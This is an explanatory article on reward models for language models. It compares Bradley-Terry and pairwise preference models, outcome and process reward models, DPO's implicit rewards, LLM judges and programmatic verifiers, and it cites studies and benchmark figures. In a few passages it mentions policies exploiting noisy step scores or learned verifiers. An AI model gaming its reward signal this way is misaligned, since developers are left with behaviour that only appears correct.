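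When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the scores also depend on which responses are in the training data. If y3 is missing from the first example, the best fit scores y2 0.69 higher than y1, which corresponds to a 2/3 probability that y2 is preferred. If y3 appears as often as the others, y1 and y2 get the same score, even though preferences between them haven't changed. A pairwise preference model with enough data and capacity would predict 2/3 in both cases.

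The choice of model can also change what a policy learns. If Group 1 is slightly smaller than the other two, y1 gets the highest score, and a policy that only maximizes reward will always produce y1; if Group 1 is slightly larger, the policy will always produce y2. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy whose responses people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. If the groups are the same size, this policy produces each response a third of the time. Game theorists call such a solution a Nash equilibrium, which is where the paper's title comes from.

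Munos and colleagues train the policy with a reward equal to the probability that its response is preferred to another policy's response. A pairwise preference model can therefore supply a reward without being a reward model, but it always needs a second response for comparison. In a summarization experiment, a large language model judge preferred their best policy to one trained with ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that this does not prove their approach is better, because the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models.

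### Testing cycles and counting comparisons

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses "general preference model" for another kind of model. It takes one response at a time, like a reward model, but outputs a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then computes a preference between two responses from their vectors. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so three evenly spaced responses form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

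To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with deliberate cycles. In one, the more honest response beat the more truthful one, the more truthful beat the more helpful, and the more helpful beat the more honest. Their model predicted 100% of the choices in all four datasets. Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same language model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

Zhang and colleagues liken the reward models' performance to random guessing, which is a little unfair because any set of scores must get at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. If all three count equally, the highest possible accuracy is 66.7%, and three of the four reward models came close to that. The researchers built the cycles themselves, so the test doesn't measure how common cycles are in real preferences.

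The vector model's advantage was smaller on ordinary data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a language model of 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. After three rounds of training, the policies trained with the vector model won more often in all four comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers. When the results were corrected for length, the policies trained with ordinary reward models did better in all four.

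The cyclic test did not include models that read two responses together. These can also represent cycles, but they take a lot of compute when there are many candidates. A reward model needs 16 evaluations to score 16 responses, whereas comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. For 100 responses, the numbers are 100 and 4,950. The vector model needs only one evaluation per response, plus a little arithmetic for each pair.

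Models that take both responses as input are also sensitive to their order. The probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A should add up to 1, but swapping the responses can change which one wins. Shuffling the order during training helps, though Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Averaging the results from both orders removes the asymmetry but doubles the number of evaluations from 4,950 to 9,900.

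## Separating outcome, process, implicit and generative reward models

"Outcome" and "process" describe whether a reward model is trained on labels for the final answer or for individual steps. "Implicit" and "generative" describe how the model produces its reward. A model's name can therefore combine a term from each pair, as in "generative process reward model".

### Outcome reward models began as "verifiers"

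In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried to improve language models at grade-school math. They collected 8,500 word problems, the GSM8K dataset, and had a model attempt each training problem 100 times. They labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. They then trained a second network, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

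With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, adding candidate solutions improved performance up to about 400 per problem, after which performance began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

The new name for this type, "outcome-supervised RM (ORM)", came from DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which also described reward models as "also known as verifiers". Later authors shortened the name to "Outcome Reward Models", as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), but *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) still uses "outcome-supervised verifier" for the same thing.

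An ORM can produce many scores for one solution. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token, and Uesato and colleagues' ORM makes one after every step. In both cases, all the predictions for a solution have the same training label, which depends on the final answer. So a model that scores every step is not necessarily a process reward model.

A reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers isn't strictly an ORM either. As Lambert points out, it is still a Bradley-Terry model, so its scores are not probabilities of being correct. An ORM learns from each solution separately, so an output of 0.9 means a 90% estimated probability that the solution is correct, without comparison to a second one. An ORM can also learn from a problem on which all 100 attempts failed, even though those attempts yield no correct/incorrect pairs. By this standard, the Anthropic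 preference models that learned from passing and failing code were not ORMs.

Some authors use "outcome reward model" (ORM) more broadly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, count any model that scores a complete response as an ORM, even if it was trained on human preferences. By their definition, the InstructGPT reward model is an ORM.

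### How an ORM differs from a value function

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from its current state if it keeps following its current policy. Cobbe and colleagues described their verifier's predictions as "a token-level value function", with some justification. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, the expected return from a half-written solution is the probability that it will end correctly, which is also what an ORM predicts.

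ORMs and value functions differ in how developers train and use them. An ORM learns from a fixed set of labeled solutions, while a value function learns from the current policy's attempts during reinforcement learning. The training algorithm uses the value function to work out whether an action turned out better than expected. Suppose a weak model finishes a half-written solution correctly 30% of the time, and further training raises this to 90%. The value should rise from 0.3 to 0.9, but an ORM trained on the weak model's attempts may still output about 0.3.

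Values and ORM outputs can also be on different scales. Lambert imagines a reward for every correct token. If each reward were one point and five correct tokens were still to come, the value would be 5, whereas an ORM's probability can't exceed 1.

### Process reward models score the steps

Uesato and colleagues also introduced the "process-supervised RM (PRM)". They showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and everything after it got "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

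On GSM8K the PRM was barely better than the ORM. When Uesato and colleagues used each to choose among 96 solutions, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with correct final answers, 4.4% contained a reasoning error with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a small difference given how much the human raters disagreed. One reason may be that the ORM's predictions matched the step labels better than the outcome labels it was trained on. The researchers warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

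At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for PRMs in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used the harder MATH dataset. Cobbe was again a co-author, but this paper called the networks "reward models". Choosing solutions with the PRM gave 78.2% correct answers, compared with 72.4% for the ORM. On questions from recent AP exams and AMC math competitions, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%.

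However, the two models were trained on different data, and the human labeling for the PRM had focused on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the large PRM to label the training data for both types of model, and process supervision again performed better. Newer models have long surpassed these scores, but the comparison helped establish PRMs' reputation.

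To get one score for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities. If a PRM gives three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the score is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171, or about 0.17.

This product is the probability that all three steps are correct, if each number is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. The low third number also shows where the solution probably went wrong. Multiplying penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60. It would be a mistake with Uesato and colleagues' PRM, which predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, so its last output is already a score for the whole solution.

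Because human step labels are expensive, many later PRMs use automatic ones. A common method lets a model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out that this measures a step's "value" instead of its "correctness". The two can differ because a model can fail to reach the answer after a correct step or recover from a wrong one.

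The table shows possible labels for a three-step solution with a mistake in the third step and a wrong final answer. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Training label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM: is the final answer correct? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRM: is this step correct? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PRM: share of ten continuations that reach the correct answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

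If the third step's mistake had happened to produce the right answer, the ORM's labels would all be 1, but the correctness labels would stay the same.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that PRMs with continuation-based labels are worse at finding wrong steps than language models prompted as judges. PRMs also have a weaker record in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues found that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning, partly because a policy can exploit noisy step scores.

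### Implicit reward models are language models read as rewards

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without training a separate reward model. Their paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The derivation starts from the ideal solution to RLHF with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, here called the reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, the ideal policy's probability is

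π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses. DPO therefore drops the last term, puts the model in training in place of the ideal policy, and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to

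reward = β log(policy probability / reference probability).

Suppose β is 0.1, and the logarithms of the probability ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. The policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about 1/148 as likely to write the rejected one. The rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, a difference of 0.7, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(0.7), or about 0.67.

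It is correct to say both that DPO needs no reward model and that it produces one. It trains no separate network, but anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute a reward for any response. A high probability doesn't by itself mean a high reward, since a stock phrase that both models are equally likely to write gets a reward of zero.

The same formula can score steps, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its parts. If the chosen response above has three steps with log-ratios of +1, +3 and −2, their rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Liu and colleagues describe ImplicitPRM, which gets step rewards this way after training only on labels for whole responses. An "implicit PRM" may therefore have been trained without step labels. Pan, Liang and Lin caution in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that such rewards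 can give too much credit to unimportant tokens and too little to important ones.

### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit reward models and ordinary ones with a scalar head, which they call explicit. They trained both types from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then measured how often each reward model ranked the better response higher.

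| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar to training data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues trace the implicit models' weakness to their reliance on exact wording. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, and making one wording more likely can make a paraphrase less likely. In a small test, both types of model learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses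 that disagreed. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly, and the explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly. The implicit models ranked paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

A competing explanation is that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but never produced a valid route.

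The implicit models trained on chat beat the explicit ones by ten points on math and code, so "poor" is too harsh a summary of the results. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models did better there.

### Generative reward models and "LLM-as-a-judge"

A generative reward model is a language model that judges a response by predicting or writing text. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether a solution is correct and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the reward.

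Other generative reward models write a critique first. Liu and colleagues describe GenRM, which writes out a check of a math answer before giving its "Yes" or "No" probability, and CLoud, which writes a critique, then gives a score through a separate scalar head. Some models state a score or name the better response in text, and software extracts the verdict. A developer can also sample several critiques and take a majority vote.

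The training labels for generative reward models vary just as much. Some models learn from correct verdicts or from critiques by a stronger model. Others are large language models (LLMs) that get no special training, only a prompt with instructions for judging, and people usually call these "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing, but Pan and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" only for models that write critiques.

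The term "LLM-as-a-judge" is also common where nobody trains a model on the verdicts. In MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the judge is given two answers and prompted to write an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It has the same input as a pairwise preference model, but it evaluates finished models, and its verdicts become rewards only if a developer trains a policy on them.

Recent accounts differ on whether generative models judge better than scalar ones. Lambert writes that generative models tend to do worse on tests of reward models. Liu and colleagues conclude that on some reasoning tasks, generative models typically do better than scalar models built on the same language model, especially at picking the best of several answers. Both can be true, because a generative model can beat a scalar model built on the same language model without beating the best scalar models.

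Other evidence favors generative models on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which existing PRMs generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. Liu and colleagues also report that how well a generative model judges is closely related to how well it reasons, so comparisons with older language models may underrate current ones. The main disadvantage of generative models is that writing a critique takes much longer than computing a single score.

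Benchmark rankings are not enough to decide which type of reward model to use. Most benchmarks measure how often a model prefers the better response, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may not predict how useful the model is for choosing answers or training a policy.

### Programs that check answers

Some training runs use no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on generated code, and returns a reward. The program is a reward function but not a reward model, because nobody trained it.

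The word "verifier" can refer to either a learned model or a program. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was a neural network, but in a paper on RLVR the verifier may be a few lines of code. A program that compares answers needs the correct answer every time it runs. An ORM needs correct answers only to label its training data, and can then score solutions to problems that have no answer supplied.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the distinction to individual steps. It describes a process reward model (PRM) as a "learned" verifier, which a policy can exploit, and proposes programs that check whether each step meets a formal specification. "Step-level verification" can therefore refer to a method with or without a reward model.

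A learned model's score can be a better training signal than a program's check of the final answer, even when the check is exactly right. Uesato and colleagues trained one policy on solutions that passed an answer check and another on solutions that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highly, although the ORM's labels came from the same kind of check. Among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% from the first policy contained a reasoning error, compared with 5.5% from the second. The human ratings were noisy, and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap. Still, the result fits the finding that their ORM had learned to recognize good steps from labels based only on final answers.

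### Why surveys classify the same models differently

Recent surveys agree on how these models work but sort them differently.

| Survey | Implicit rewards | Generative reward models | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | A third class beside discriminative and generative | A separate class | Outside the main scope |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | A kind of discriminative model | A separate class | Separate from reward models |
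| Wu, 2025 | "Model-free" | "Model-based" | "Model-free" |
| Pan and colleagues, 2026 | A form of reward shaping | A separate class, split into probability-based and critique-based | Separate from model-based rewards |

In these surveys, a discriminative reward model gives a score without generating any text. Liu and colleagues put implicit models in this class because they too produce only a number. Zhong and colleagues classify implicit models separately because the number comes from a language model's probabilities, not from a scalar head. Pan and colleagues discuss them under reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier.

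*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses the broadest definition of "reward model", which includes "model-free" ones such as DPO and hand-written rules. By default, though, the paper uses the term for trained models.

Surveys can classify even a well-known model differently. Lightman and colleagues' PRM labels each step by predicting a token. Pan and colleagues cite it as an example of a probability-based generative model, while Liu and colleagues list it as discriminative.
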